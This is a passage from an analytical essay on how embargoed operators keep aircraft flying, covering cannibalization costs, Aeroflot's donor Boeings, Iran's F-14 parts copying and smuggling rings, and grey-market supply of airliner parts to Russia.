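Flying less reduces w. If each aircraft flies half as much and wear depends only on flying, w falls to 0.1 and the fleet settles at 30 aircraft instead of 15, but total flying stays the same. The extra aircraft are useful to an air force, which values interceptors partly for being ready to take off, but much less useful to an airline, which earns money only from flights. Iran's working F-14 fleet shrank far more slowly than the one in the example. It halved about every 16 years if ten of the original 79 aircraft still worked in early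 2026. This slow decline suggests light flying, outside parts or both.

The formula is only a rough guide, since w is not constant. It rises as machines age and falls if local workshops learn to repair parts they once threw away.

### What the swaps cost

The Air Force and Navy reported spending about 5.3 million extra hours on their 850,000 cannibalizations, equivalent to more than 500 mechanics working full-time for five years. In fiscal 2000, each one added 7.2 hours in the Air Force and 5.2 in the Navy. The Defense Department replied that this was a "negligible percentage" of all maintenance time, and the extra time for a single swap does seem small. At those rates, the 19 moves in the example would add about 100 to 140 hours, which is very little work for 19 aircraft.

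The labour becomes a burden when crews have to swap the same parts repeatedly. GAO found that mechanics had removed or reinstalled one major component of the EA-6B, a jamming aircraft, 16 times in six days, using four aircraft. The Navy averaged 8.8 cannibalizations per 100 flying hours in fiscal 2000. Its F-14Ds had the highest rate, at 32.8, or about one every three hours, and its F-14As, the version that Iran flew, had a rate of 14.3. Old age only partly explained the problem, since the F/A-18E, then two years old on average, had a rate of 21.5.

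Mechanics also swap parts to find faults. If they lack test equipment, good manuals or training, they can fit a part they know works and see whether the problem goes away. The Navy's inspector general listed all three as causes of cannibalization, and at least one study suggested that up to half of the Navy's cases were unrelated to supply. An embargo is therefore likely to increase swapping both by making parts scarce and by cutting off the manufacturer's help with diagnosing faults.

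Every removal risks damage. Air Force staff told GAO that removing one cockpit gauge also meant removing its wiring, which wore out after several removals and had to be replaced. The swapped part is also a used one and may fail early. In the formula, cannibalization raises w. If careless removals increase w from 0.2 to 0.25, the fleet settles at 12 aircraft instead of 15.

Cannibalization also makes maintenance records less reliable. According to Navy policy, a swap doubles the paperwork, which matters most for life-limited parts. If crews log 98 percent of moves correctly, a part that has moved ten times has only an 82 percent chance of having a complete history.

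Some donor aircraft never fly again, because the easiest place to find the next part is usually a machine that is already in pieces. US guidance said that a cannibalized aircraft should not stay grounded for more than 30 days in a row if possible, but GAO found one that had not flown for over 300 days and lacked 111 parts. A maintenance officer thought it would take more than 1,000 hours to restore. Four F/A-18s, grounded for between two and a half and almost five years, were missing so many parts that Navy staff called them the "wind chimes". A depot estimated that reassembling one would cost $568,000 if its squadron supplied all the missing and failed parts.

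Two Air Force bases, in Virginia and Alaska, reduced the problem by having their squadrons take turns providing one donor aircraft and a team to manage it. Fewer aircraft became donors, and those that did returned to service sooner. But rotation works only if new parts arrive to replace those taken from the donor. An owner with no supplier may do better to strip a few machines completely and protect the rest from repeated handling.

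Donors also distort availability figures. If the owner of the 40 aircraft writes off its six donors, availability rises from 85 to 100 percent, even though the same 34 aircraft are flying.

### Aeroflot's donor aircraft

A company can also buy machines to strip for parts. Volga-Dnepr, a Russian cargo group, had Boeing freighters that sanctions had left almost useless. Those of its subsidiary Atran had not flown since March 2022, according to Air Cargo News' *Freighters may be solution to Aeroflot's scramble for aircraft parts*. They were good donors because stripping them did not reduce their owner's flights.

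In August 2025 the Aeroflot Group, Russia's largest airline company, signed financial leases for eight aircraft, according to Interfax's *Aeroflot signs financial lease agreements for eight aircraft in August* (2025), which cited the group's accounts. The accounts did not make clear who the other party was. The next month Kommersant reported that Aeroflot would receive eight freighters from Volga-Dnepr, six Boeing 737-800s and two 747-400s, and would most likely use them for parts. Volga-Dnepr had already reached a settlement with the aircraft's owner, the Irish leasing company AerCap, according to Air Cargo News's summary of the Kommersant report. Aeroflot's airlines fly passenger versions of both models, as Charter 97's *Russian Aeroflot Will Dismantle Eight Boeing Airplanes For Spare Parts At Once* (2025) noted, so many of the parts should fit.

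The price was about 130 million, in euros according to Air Cargo News and in dollars according to Charter 97. Dollars seem more likely, because Air Data News' *Aeroflot Group confirms addition of eight used aircraft, including freighters* puts the price at roughly 10 billion roubles, about $125 million at the time.

Ukrainian intelligence then publicised the deal as a sign of collapse. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Sanctions and Cannibalism Are Destroying russia’s Civil Aviation* (2025) called it the first time a Russian passenger airline had bought cargo aircraft solely to dismantle them. The agency serves a country at war with Russia and wants the sanctions to look effective. Its account of the aircraft and the price matches Kommersant's, published days earlier, so it may be repeating the newspaper and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

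Aeroflot's accounts for the first nine months of 2025 match the number and models of aircraft in Kommersant's report. They show two 747 freighters and two 737 freighters going to its subsidiary Rossiya, and four more 737-800s to its low-cost airline Pobeda, according to www1.ru's *"Aeroflot", awaiting hundreds of MC-21s, will dismantle competitors* (2025). But Aeroflot did not say where the freighters came from, as Air Cargo News pointed out in December, and the plan to dismantle the aircraft comes from press reports. Air Data News suggests that the eight Boeings Aeroflot began dismantling in October may not be the same eight. A single deal is more likely, though, than two separate batches of eight Boeings within a few months.

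The accounts put the group's fleet at 360 aircraft, including the new arrivals. If Kommersant is right, Aeroflot bought eight of those 360 to take apart.

The Russian news site www1.ru (2025) published a defence of the practice, arguing that every aircraft part has a service life set by its manufacturer and that even an old jet can contain new parts, fitted when earlier ones failed. The article is right about old jets, but only life-limited parts have a set service life. Tracking parts also depends on accurate records, though a batch of jets that one group operated and then parked is probably better documented than parts bought through a chain of middlemen.

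Eight donor aircraft are a modest help to a group of this size. Six 737s have twelve engines and six of each part that a jet has only one of. If each jet needs a replacement for such a part every five years, six spares will supply 30 jets for one year.

The Ukrainian service also warned that Russia's fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026 if conditions did not change. That has not happened at the largest airlines. A fifth of their fleet stood idle in June 2026, or 130 airliners according to Kommersant's *Великий почин* (2026), and The Moscow Times reported that Aeroflot Group was keeping most of its aircraft in service. The comparison is imperfect because the service must have counted other kinds of aircraft too. It started from 1,500 to 1,800 Western-made civil aircraft, far more than the 544 Airbus and Boeing jets the airlines had before the embargo.

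Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, a separate agency with the same interest, made a more specific claim in July 2026. It said that Russian airlines had in some cases dismantled a new, fully equipped aircraft to keep about ten others flying (Chyrenko, 2026, *Цивільна авіація РФ виживає завдяки "авіаканібалізму"*). The directorate did not identify the aircraft or the airlines. One donor could supply ten jets that each lack a different part, but ten twin-engined jets that are each short of an engine would need five donors.

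## Copied parts and home-made repairs

Once the stocks and donor machines are used up, an owner who can't buy enough parts has to make or repair them at home. In the radar example, imports of three radars a year supported 15 aircraft. If a local workshop makes three more a year and they last as long as the originals, the fleet settles at 30. If the copies last half as long, it settles at 22. Even with no local production, repairing half of the radars that mechanics would otherwise scrap also brings the fleet to 30.

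Copying parts is also legal and common outside an embargo. Aviation authorities certify some copies as equivalent to the original under parts manufacturer approval (PMA). Aviacionline's *Russia Advances Legislation for Domestic Production of Aircraft Spare Parts* (2025) gives the example of Pratt & Whitney, an American engine maker that sells such parts for a rival's engine, the CFM56. IATA, the airlines' trade association, devoted its *Approved Alternative Parts (PMA Parts) Webinar* (2025) to them. But companies that make PMA parts can buy the right alloys, test equipment and unused samples, which an embargoed owner often can't.

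### From a sample to a working part

To copy a steel hinge pin from an aircraft's landing gear, engineers first measure it with a probe that touches it at many points. For parts with internal passages, they can use an X-ray scanner. The measurements may be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but they are of a worn pin. After ten years in a hinge, it is thinner than when it was new, probably more so on one side. Unused spares are better to measure, but the owner has few to give up.

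Next the engineers identify the pin's material. A spectrometer identifies the elements in the steel within minutes, but it doesn't show how the maker heated and cooled it. That treatment can leave the same steel soft enough to bend or hard enough to crack. The engineers therefore cut the pin up, test its hardness from the surface to the core and study the grain of the metal under a microscope. These tests show what the treatment did to the steel, but the engineers have to work out how to reproduce it by trial and error. This is far harder for a turbine blade, which in many modern engines is a single crystal of nickel alloy with cooling channels inside and a heat-resistant coating outside.

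Then come the tolerances. A drawing gives each dimension as a range, and a sample is only one point in it. Suppose the maker allows pins from 19.97 to 19.99 mm and holes from 20.00 to 20.02 mm, so that every pin fits every hole. An engineer who measures a single pin at 19.99 mm and allows 0.01 mm either way will make some pins of 20.00 mm, and a few of those will jam. More samples help. If the maker's parts are spread evenly over the permitted range, n unworn samples cover, on average, this share of it:

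share covered = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Two samples cover a third of the range, five cover two-thirds, and covering 90 percent takes 19.

The fourth step is tooling: moulds, dies, jigs, and machine tools precise enough to hold the tolerances. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025), a study for King's College London, reports that Russia has had persistent trouble obtaining machine tools for its air force and airlines. Tooling also costs more per part when the fleet is small. A $200,000 die adds $5,000 to the cost of each part if the owner needs 40, and $50 if the owner needs 4,000.

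The main obstacle to testing a copied part is the lack of the maker's data. The maker knows what load a landing-gear pin carries in a hard landing, whereas the copier has to guess, or fit sensors to an aircraft and fly it. Testing also requires many parts. If n parts pass and none fail, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, thirty passes rule out a failure rate above roughly 10 percent, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes.

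Finally, somebody has to approve the part for use. An air force can do this itself, but an airline needs approval from its country's aviation authority. If the government badly wants the aircraft to keep flying, approval may be the easiest of the six steps.

Shape is easier to copy than anything else because all of it is there in the sample.

| Item | What engineers can learn from a sample | What they still have to work out |
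|---|---|---|
| Seat frame | Shape and alloy | Little, if they can make it stronger than necessary |
| Turbine blade | Shape and elements in the alloy | How to cast and coat it, and how long it will last |
| Rubber seal | Shape and main ingredients | Additives, curing, and how it ages in hot oil |
| Circuit board | Layout and standard chips | What the custom chips do, and who could make them |
| Software | The exact code, if it isn't locked | How to change it safely |

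Software differs from other parts because a perfect copy may take only seconds to make, and the owner can load it into a repaired computer. But the copy lacks the readable source code that the programmers worked from, so correcting a fault or making the software accept a new part may take months.

### Iran's self-sufficiency jihad

Iran's air force had depended on American help more than any other branch of the military, and after 1979 it decided to make its own spare parts. *Iran's Air Forces* (Nadimi, 2005) describes how teams of experts formed links with universities and technical schools. The air force's Industrial Research Unit became the Self-Sufficiency Jihad directorate (jihad here means a concerted effort). By the last stages of the war with Iraq, it had set up heavy-overhaul workshops at several air bases.

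While experts had worn or damaged equipment apart for overhaul, they also drew blueprints of its parts so that Iran could copy them later. Overhaul shops suited this work because they handle the same part from many aircraft and can measure many examples. Iran also shared many of its Western systems with China, which used similar methods and helped Iran set up production lines. China presumably wanted a close look at American equipment, and Iran got help with tooling, probably one of the weakest steps in its production.

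Staffing remained a problem. In the early years after the revolution the air force failed to build the schools it needed to train new technicians, and Sattari Air University, founded after the war, only partly made up for this. By 2005 experienced technicians were retiring in growing numbers, and the air force was pooling the rest in central task forces. Nadimi says continuing maintenance problems contributed to several major air disasters in the previous decade.

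The best-known estimate is that Iran could make only about 15 percent of the F-14's parts. Stephen Bogni, the head of arms export investigations at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, gave that figure in 2007, soon after the US Navy retired the aircraft, and the New York Sun's *Iran Obtains Sensitive American Military Equipment in Pentagon Sale* reported it. The list of Iran's products in Nadimi's analysis sounds much more impressive: avionics, communications gear, two types of engine, airframes, refuelling equipment, flight simulators, and guided bombs and missiles.

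These accounts are compatible. A country can make two types of engine without being able to make the F-14's. Iran's new jet trainer and its Saegheh fighter were both still prototypes, and the Saegheh was based on the F-5E, a much simpler aircraft than the F-14. Bogni was warning that Iran would try harder to buy F-14 parts, and a low figure made that warning more persuasive. It is unclear whether he meant 15 percent of the types of part, the number of parts or their value.

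Even an exact figure for the share of parts Iran could copy would not show what share of the fleet could fly, because the scarcest part sets the limit. Copying 15 percent of the parts might return many jets to service if it included the part that most of the grounded jets lacked, or none if it covered only the easy parts. Workshops had good reason to start with the scarcest parts, but those were probably also among the hardest to make.

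### Phoenix batteries and the Hawk

The scarce parts included the thermal battery that powers the Phoenix missile's electronics in flight. A shortage of these batteries halted the missile's use in 1986. The battery's electrolyte, which carries charge between the terminals, is a salt that stays solid and inactive in storage. At launch, a small pyrotechnic charge melts the salt, and the battery delivers a strong current once, for seconds or minutes.

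A thermal battery contains a stack of pressed powder discs. An engineer can identify the ingredients by analysis, but the battery's performance also depends on their purity, the grain size, the pressure used to form the discs and how dry the room was during assembly. Fully testing a battery uses it up, so a workshop that fires 30 from a batch of 100 without a failure still can't rule out a few duds among the other 70.

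Iran had more success with some other Phoenix faults. An officer whom Smithsonian magazine calls Captain Rassi said that technicians from Hughes, the missile's American maker, sabotaged 16 missiles before leaving, and that Iran later repaired them all. The repairs used parts stolen from the US Navy, so they are evidence that Iran had skilled mechanics and smugglers, not that it could copy the parts.

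Iran also adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile that it already had. According to Nadimi, the air force produced a version for aircraft, called the Sedjil. Copying a Phoenix battery means reproducing something without its recipe, whereas substituting the Hawk let engineers start with a complete missile. The difficult work was connecting it to the aircraft, which required a mounting strong enough to carry it, wiring to pass it the target's position, and a radar signal it could follow.

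The Hawk-based Sedjil is less capable than the Phoenix. The Phoenix switched on its own radar for the last part of its flight, so the F-14 could turn away before the missile hit. A Hawk follows the reflections of a radar beam that must be kept on the target from elsewhere. With the Sedjil, the fighter has to supply that beam, so it must keep facing its enemy. The Hawk also has only a fraction of the Phoenix's range. An F-14 carrying Sedjils might count as armed and available, but it could not do the job the Shah had bought it to do. Nadimi lists the Sedjil among the weapons that Iran had produced, but this does not show that it ever shot anything down.

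### Russian parts for Western airliners

Russian firms also started with the easy parts. In 2022 Rosaviatsia, Russia's aviation authority, authorised five organisations to design minor changes to aircraft and approve repair documents, according to AirInsight's *Russian Spares for Airbus and Boeing Aircraft*. One was S7 Technics, the maintenance arm of S7, the country's largest private airline. AVweb's *Russia To Start Making Bootleg Boeing, Airbus Parts* reported that the first parts the authority approved were cabin items such as seats and galley equipment.

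By May 2026 Russian firms were also making brake discs and components for electrical power and air conditioning, according to the authority's head, Dmitry Yadrov (TASS, *Russia produces components for foreign aircraft*). Brake discs are a logical next step because they wear out steadily and a test rig can repeat a landing stop thousands of times. A unit of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, has a certificate to restore carbon discs for two Russian airliners and says this covers foreign aircraft too (www1.ru, 2025). S7 makes aviation fasteners at its plant in Berdsk and planned to start repairing the landing-gear struts of foreign aircraft there in 2026 (Kunitsyna, *S7 планирует вложить почти 6 млрд рублей в развитие выпуска авиакомпонентов*).

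Engine repair has gone further than the list of parts might suggest. In late 2022, S7 Technics opened a workshop at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport to overhaul the CFM56 engines that power many Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s. *В России научились ремонтировать американские двигатели General Electric CF34* (Dexter, 2026) reports that the workshop had overhauled 380 engines by September 2026, 317 of them for other airlines. At that rate of about 100 a year, if all 467 Western jets flying in 2023 had two CFM56s, each engine would be overhauled about every nine years. The real interval is shorter because many of the jets have other engines. The count does not show where the replacement parts came from, and Russian workshops still cannot overhaul the newest Western engines.

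Prior experience seems to have greatly shortened the time S7 needed to start its own engine repairs. S7 Technics was already repairing CFM56 engines on the wing before 2022, and needed less than a year to open its overhaul shop. For the CF34 engines on its 17 Embraer jets, S7 had relied on General Electric under a seven-year contract worth $85 million. According to Aviation Week's *Russia’s S7 Says It Mastered Repairs Of Another Western Turbofan*, S7 began repairing those engines itself only in 2025, three years after General Electric left. S7 may also have considered the CF34s less urgent because it had fewer of them.

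Permission to service an engine may not include permission to overhaul it. In August 2026 the airline Azur Air gained approval to work on the engines of its Boeing 767s. Prime's *Azur Air сможет самостоятельно обслуживать двигатели Boeing 767* (2026) says this covers periodic maintenance, modifications, component replacement, storage and test runs, but does not list heavy overhaul. The regulator does not approve everything. In June it had said that three of the airline's nine aircraft would temporarily leave service because of abnormal engine readings.

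Aeroflot spent about 2.7 billion roubles on a plant meant to overhaul up to 70 CFM56 engines a year, but its board then refused to approve the project, as the German aviation site airliners.de reported in *Aeroflot stoppt Bau von eigener MRO-Anlage für Triebwerke* (2026).

The approval rules at first favoured imports. A March 2022 decree let airlines fly without updated documents from the original developer and accept parts with quality papers from China, Turkey, India or the United Arab Emirates. According to Aviacionline, people drafting a later bill complained that fitting an imported part with Chinese papers was easier than fitting a Russian one. The complaint is plausible, although specialists from Yakovlev, which makes the Superjet regional airliner, helped with the bill and had an interest in Russian parts. The bill became law in 2025 and created a Russian equivalent of Parts Manufacturer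 Approval (PMA), with Rosaviatsia as the certifier.

Yakovlev also says the number of components Russia can repair rose from 59 at the start of 2022 to 422 in 2025. The Superjet has many foreign components, so most of these may be Superjet parts rather than parts for Airbuses and Boeings.

The Superjet is also Russia's main case of substitution. Russia is replacing its original engine, the jointly made Russian and French SaM-146, with its own PD-8, which Yadrov says took six years to develop. Even with a working substitute, airlines may not be able to afford to install it. The aircraft effectively had to be rebuilt after 2022, and Aeroflot's chief executive, Sergei Alexandrovsky, has warned that all operators' Superjet fleets will gradually shrink without a subsidy for changing the engines (Meduza's *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines* (2026)).

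Official claims about self-sufficiency deserve little weight. In August 2026 the industry ministry said that Russia was the only country to produce all aircraft components domestically, according to Sputnik's *Russia Producing All Aircraft Components Domestically* (2026). Eight months earlier Anatoly Gaydansky, who runs the Russian parts maker Aerocomposite, had said that domestic producers "aren't even close" to meeting the industry's needs. He said electronics were especially weak and admitted that manufacturers still bought key parts from friendly countries, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Aircraft Industry Struggles to Replace Western Parts, Executive Says* (2025). Gaydansky had no obvious reason to understate his own industry's abilities, and the industry is unlikely to have closed the gap in eight months. Yadrov also called Russia the only country that builds aircraft without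 outside help, but said in the same interview that work on a water and vacuum system for the Superjet was still under way.

### Repairs that only Russia recognises

Foreign regulators do not recognise Russian approval of these parts. AIN's *Russian MRO Set to Make Parts for Western-built Aircraft* (2023) reports that parts the original maker has not authorised invalidate an aircraft's airworthiness under international aviation conventions and make it effectively unusable outside Russia. AVweb notes that even an unapproved seat can have this effect. This hardly matters for a jet that flies only inside Russia, until someone wants to sell it or fly it abroad.

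In 2025 Russia's industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said Moscow would press Airbus and Boeing to recognise repairs Russian firms had made under sanctions. He acknowledged that the firms had worked without the licensing checks the manufacturers require, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022*. He also wanted the release of about $500 million worth of paid-for parts stuck in the United States, according to www1.ru's *US Blocks Delivery of $500 Million Worth of Paid Aircraft Parts* (2025).

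Recognition would be slow even for a willing manufacturer, because its engineers would have to establish what each workshop did, which parts it fitted and what they were made of. They might find it cheaper to replace every copied part. Airbus probably could not lawfully begin this work now, because the EU's ban on technical assistance to Russian airlines covers testing, maintenance and consulting. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has made clear in its guidance that the ban also covers spoken advice.

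## Grey-market supply through middlemen

An owner who can't copy a part can try to buy one on the grey market, the trade in genuine or used goods outside the maker's authorised channels. Under an embargo, this trade usually runs through middlemen in third countries, who buy the part from a distributor, a workshop or another owner and send it on. These middlemen supply most of g in the formula g/w, which gives the size at which a shrinking fleet settles.

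### Which parts are easy to find

Parts are easiest to find for widely used equipment. American factories built more than 5,000 F-4s, and about a dozen countries flew them. More than twenty countries flew the F-5. An Iranian buyer who needed an F-4 part could try other air forces, their repair contractors and the dealers who bought their surplus. According to the CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1984), Iran had obtained American aircraft parts from Israel and parts for CH-47 transport helicopters from Italy. The assessment does not specify which aircraft the Israeli parts were for, but Israel flew F-4s and never owned an F-14.

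Iran was the only foreign country that the United States allowed to buy the F-14, as the Washington Examiner's *The Ultimate Export Control* (2007) pointed out. Any F-14 part outside Iran therefore belonged to the US Navy or had come from the Navy or its suppliers, and a middleman who asked for one was probably buying for Iran.

The grey-market supply of a part depends on how many operators use that part, even if few fly the aircraft it is wanted for. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Receives Smuggled Surplus F-14 Parts* lists components that Iran reportedly wanted for its F-14s. They include the Vulcan cannon and the Sparrow missile, which F-4s also carried, and the J85 engine, which powers the F-5 and not the F-14. Iran could look for all of these among supplies for other aircraft, but not for the hydraulics that moved the F-14's swing wings.

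A large used market also helps. When an airline retires a Boeing 737, a dismantling firm can sell its engines, landing gear and electronics to the operators of thousands of others. Small parts are easier to move because they travel as ordinary parcels, but a determined buyer can also get large ones. New Airbus engines have reached Russia since 2022, according to European Pravda's *Finnish media outlet discovers how Russia continues to obtain spare parts* (2025).

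Weak tracking may matter more than size. A bolt or rubber seal normally has no serial number of its own, so nobody can connect it with a particular sale. A flight computer has one, but its maker may lose track of it after the first buyer.

### Thieves, brokers and the White House

In July 1985 federal agents arrested members of a ring that had been stealing F-14 parts for Iran from inside the US Navy. Those arrested included a storekeeper on the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and a civilian warehouse worker in San Diego. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Theft Ring Linked to Iran Undetected for Years*, the ring ordered parts through the Navy's own supply system for carriers based in California, then stole or intercepted them. The parts went to London on commercial flights, in cartons labelled as car parts or medical supplies. The cartons contained attack computers, fuel controls and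 amplifier parts for the F-14's radar, along with washers and rings.

The ring took few precautions. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Thefts Probe Delayed by Agencies’ Turf Battles* (1985) reports that the couple at its centre carried boxes to the shipper themselves, gave their own addresses and discussed the business openly by telephone. An anonymous letter had named the couple to the authorities in March 1983. Customs agents first intercepted a shipment 21 months later, after 18 had gone to London.

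The agencies caused much of the delay. The FBI did nothing for nine months and then dropped the case after a brief look. Customs hid its investigation from the Navy because it feared a leak. When a judge finally approved wiretaps, Customs had one agent who spoke Tagalog, a main language of the suspects, and the FBI had none.

Agents eventually searched eight of the 26 known shipments and recovered equipment worth more than $2.5 million. They let some parts through to keep the investigation going, after deliberately damaging the most sensitive ones. A damaged part may have hindered Iran more than a seized one, since its mechanics would have had to fit or test the part before they found the fault.

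Two brothers who ran a ring smuggling stolen F-14 parts to Iran received prison sentences of 13 and 18 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Brothers Get Prison, Fines for Smuggling Stolen Jet Parts to Iran* (1987) estimates that the parts were worth $7 million and says the smuggling lasted from 1981 or earlier to 1985. Some parts were worth about $100,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Assumes Soviets Saw Diverted Missile Hardware*. If every part had been worth that much, the ring would have supplied 70, or roughly one a year for each of the fifteen or so F-14s then in regular use.

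Iran did worse with commercial arms brokers. The CIA reported that West European dealers had sent Tehran hundreds of offers, some for F-15 fighters and Leopard II tanks that the sellers were unlikely to have. Many hoped to take a large deposit and disappear. The agency estimated that Iran had lost several hundred million dollars or more by the end of 1982. It also thought grey-market purchases came to no more than a few percent of Iran's deals with governments. Iran's known arms purchases totalled about $4.6 billion by the end of 1983, and even 5 percent of that is only $230 million. Iran may therefore have lost more money to fraud than the grey-market arms it received were worth, though the CIA admitted it had little detailed information on these deals.

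The American government itself supplied Iran during the Iran-Contra affair of 1985 and 1986, when officials secretly sold it weapons in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Export Law Blog's *Tehran's Tomcats* (2007) puts F-14 parts at the top of the list of parts delivered. This may be an exaggeration, because the best-documented shipments contained anti-tank missiles and parts for Hawk missiles.

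### Buying from the Pentagon's surplus

*Tomcat and Mouse* (Salisbury, 2017) examines the networks that tried to buy American fighter parts for Iran between 1979 and 2016. Pursuing these networks took up a relatively large share of American export enforcement in that period. Some of the parts came from the Pentagon, which sells surplus equipment to the public and is supposed to destroy or disable sensitive items first.

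In 2000 a company called Multicore bought fighter parts from the Pentagon's surplus office. Investigators later confiscated the parts for export control violations and returned them to the same office, which sold them again in 2005 to an allegedly Iranian company, according to the Arms Control Association. The National Interest's *From America with Missiles* says that federal agents began investigating 18 companies that had supplied Multicore with aircraft parts.

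GAO investigators tested the surplus system by posing as private buyers. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2006) reports that they paid $914 for sensitive items that had cost the military $461,427, including 12 microcircuits used in the F-14. They also identified at least 79 buyers who had obtained 2,669 sensitive items in about eight months. Investigators posing as contractors took another $1.1 million worth of equipment from two surplus warehouses, where staff helped them load it into a van. A smuggler buying for Iran could have done the same with a plausible story.

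The Pentagon ordered a halt to sales of F-14 parts on 31 January 2007 but sold about 1,400 more in February. According to GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007), the surplus office had added these parts to its list of controlled items but had not properly updated the automated system that screened its sales website. These were less sensitive F-14 parts, which the rules did not require anyone to destroy. The office began trying to recover them, but some customers denied receiving any.

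In September 2006 the office sold 295 items that it should have destroyed or disabled, but the same investigation detected no such sales in the following six months. GAO's investigators compared the stock numbers of about ten million items with the Pentagon's control lists, so they would have missed any item with the wrong code. Another tenth of the goods on offer had no valid number to compare.

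By then some parts had left the Pentagon's control. GAO's investigators bought two F-14 components from separate sellers on eBay. In *Internet Sales*, Kutz (2008) told Congress that only Iran's military could still use them, since the United States had retired its fleet. One of the sellers had sold other goods to buyers in Bulgaria, Hong Kong and Russia.

Private owners had obtained whole aircraft too. In March 2007 federal agents seized four F-14s in California after a sting over the sale of a cockpit canopy. The Navy should have scrapped the jets in the late 1990s, but an official had improperly approved the sale of three to a scrap company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parts sale sparked seizure of F-14s*. Military technicians dismantled the jets at the airports where they stood.

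The Pentagon later shredded its retired F-14s, which removed the main source of parts. It lost little by doing so because only Iran still needed them. Shredding also keeps the parts out of reach if someone later forgets to update a list.

### After the shredding

A case that began in 2009 suggests how much harder F-14 parts had become to buy. Stricker's *Case Study* (2016) describes an American indictment of two men in California and two in Iran, whose customer was probably the Iranian air force. The California men, who pleaded not guilty, allegedly sent thousands of O-rings to Iran through Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). These were simple seals with many civilian uses, and they cost little more than a dollar each. When one of the men asked a distributor for oxygen equipment and other fighter parts, the distributor recognised them as F-14 parts and referred him to a supplier who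 was an undercover federal agent. The agent's quotations led to a proposed deal worth up to $3.6 million, but Stricker mentions no delivery.

The effect on Iran's fleet is harder to measure. The air-show estimate of two dozen combat-ready F-14s dates from 2018, more than a decade after the shredding began. Either Iran had other sources of parts, including its own stocks and workshops, or the observers overestimated the number.

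Parts for more common aircraft remained available. In 2018 a British court jailed a pensioner for shipping F-4 and MiG parts to Iran through front companies in Dubai and Malaysia. The business had earned him almost $7 million, according to SOFREP. Iran International reported in 2025 that two companies run by a Swedish national had more recently received American aviation parts and re-exported them to Iran.

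### Counting the parts that reach Russia

Russian airlines fly some of the world's most common jets, so their position is much closer to that of Iran's F-4 squadrons. In Russian customs records obtained from a commercial data company, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found about 4,000 shipments of Airbus and Boeing parts between February 2022 and September 2024, worth at least €1 billion, according to Euromaidan Press' *YLE* (2025). More than 360 firms took part. Nearly 100 of them operated from the UAE, where almost a third of the shipments originated. The trade is legal there because the UAE has not imposed sanctions on Russia.

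Air Data News' *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts* notes that Yle's total leaves out other manufacturers, so the total is a minimum. Customs records also contain only what somebody declared, so they can't show whether a part was genuine or whether an airline fitted it.

Reuters had earlier used customs data to add up the value of Western parts of all kinds, but only those sent directly to Russian airlines and their maintenance units. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian airlines continue to import western spare parts for aircraft maintenance* puts the total at $1.2 billion between May 2022 and June 2023.

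Matthews, Joyner and colleagues (2025) traced parts sent through India back to their Western sellers, which neither count did. Their investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions*, matched import and export records using the code on each cargo's bill of lading, along with serial and product numbers. They followed more than 700 cargoes from Western companies to India and on to Russia. Over 40 percent appeared to have started in the United States, and a third came from European airports. The reporters did not suggest that the Western sellers had broken the law or knew where the parts would end up. Their method could find only cargoes whose identifiers matched, so it would miss parts whose paperwork was changed on the way.

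| Count | Period | Value | Average per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | May 2022 to June 2023 | $1.2 billion | $86 million | Western parts sent directly to airlines and their maintenance units |
| Yle | February 2022 to September 2024 | €1 billion ($1.17 billion) | $37 million | Airbus and Boeing parts |
| Matthews and colleagues | January 2023 to September 2024 | Over $50 million | $2.4 million | Cargoes traced from Western companies through India |

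Reuters' monthly figure is more than twice Yle's. Parts from other makers, including engine makers, probably explain some of the difference, and airlines may have bought more in the first year to rebuild their stocks. The Indian figure is far smaller, and that investigation is more useful for its information on the middlemen.

Some of the middlemen were new to aviation. One Delhi company, registered in 2015 as a clothing retailer, turned to aircraft parts in 2023, and its revenue rose from almost nothing to about €2.8 million a year. Another, formed in late 2021, sold almost exclusively to Russia. An Indian lawyer told reporters that several such firms had done little business in Western markets before the war. Losing access to those markets would therefore be a mild punishment.

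### Mark-ups, missing parts and fakes

The documented mark-ups vary widely. Matthews and colleagues describe an American case in which prosecutors alleged that an Indian dealer had bought a $500,000 flight display in the United States and sent it to Russia. According to emails that investigators obtained, the dealer and an Austrian partner were to earn $15,000 each and a Russian broker $30,000, a total of 12 percent of the price. The dealer denied the charges. In the California case, one of the accused also added 12 percent to the price of O-rings.

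The Dossier Center, an investigative group founded by the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky, reported much higher figures. According to BlackSeaNews' *ФСБ контролює підпільні постачання для Boeing і Airbus до РФ*, the center found that one group of companies, Protector, had met up to half of the largest Russian airlines' needs for scarce parts, at two to five times world prices. A 12 percent commission and a fivefold price can both be real, because an airline pays for every layer of middlemen, freight and risk, and may have no other seller.

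If declared customs values include these mark-ups, the totals overstate how many parts Russia received. The Dossier investigation put the illegal trade at about $1 billion a year, close to the rate that Reuters found. At two to five times the normal price, $1 billion buys parts normally worth $200 million to $500 million.

Buyers also risk paying for parts that never arrive. In July 2026 Moscow police arrested Protector's senior managers in a fraud case involving about 12 billion roubles, roughly $150 million at the previous year's exchange rate. According to *МВД расследует крупное хищение при поставках авиазапчастей* (Cheprunova, 2026), Rosaviatsia, the aviation authority, had provided the money to buy parts for leading airlines. The police say the managers took advances, moved the money out through companies they controlled, and told customers that the parts were in warehouses abroad and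 would arrive after full payment.

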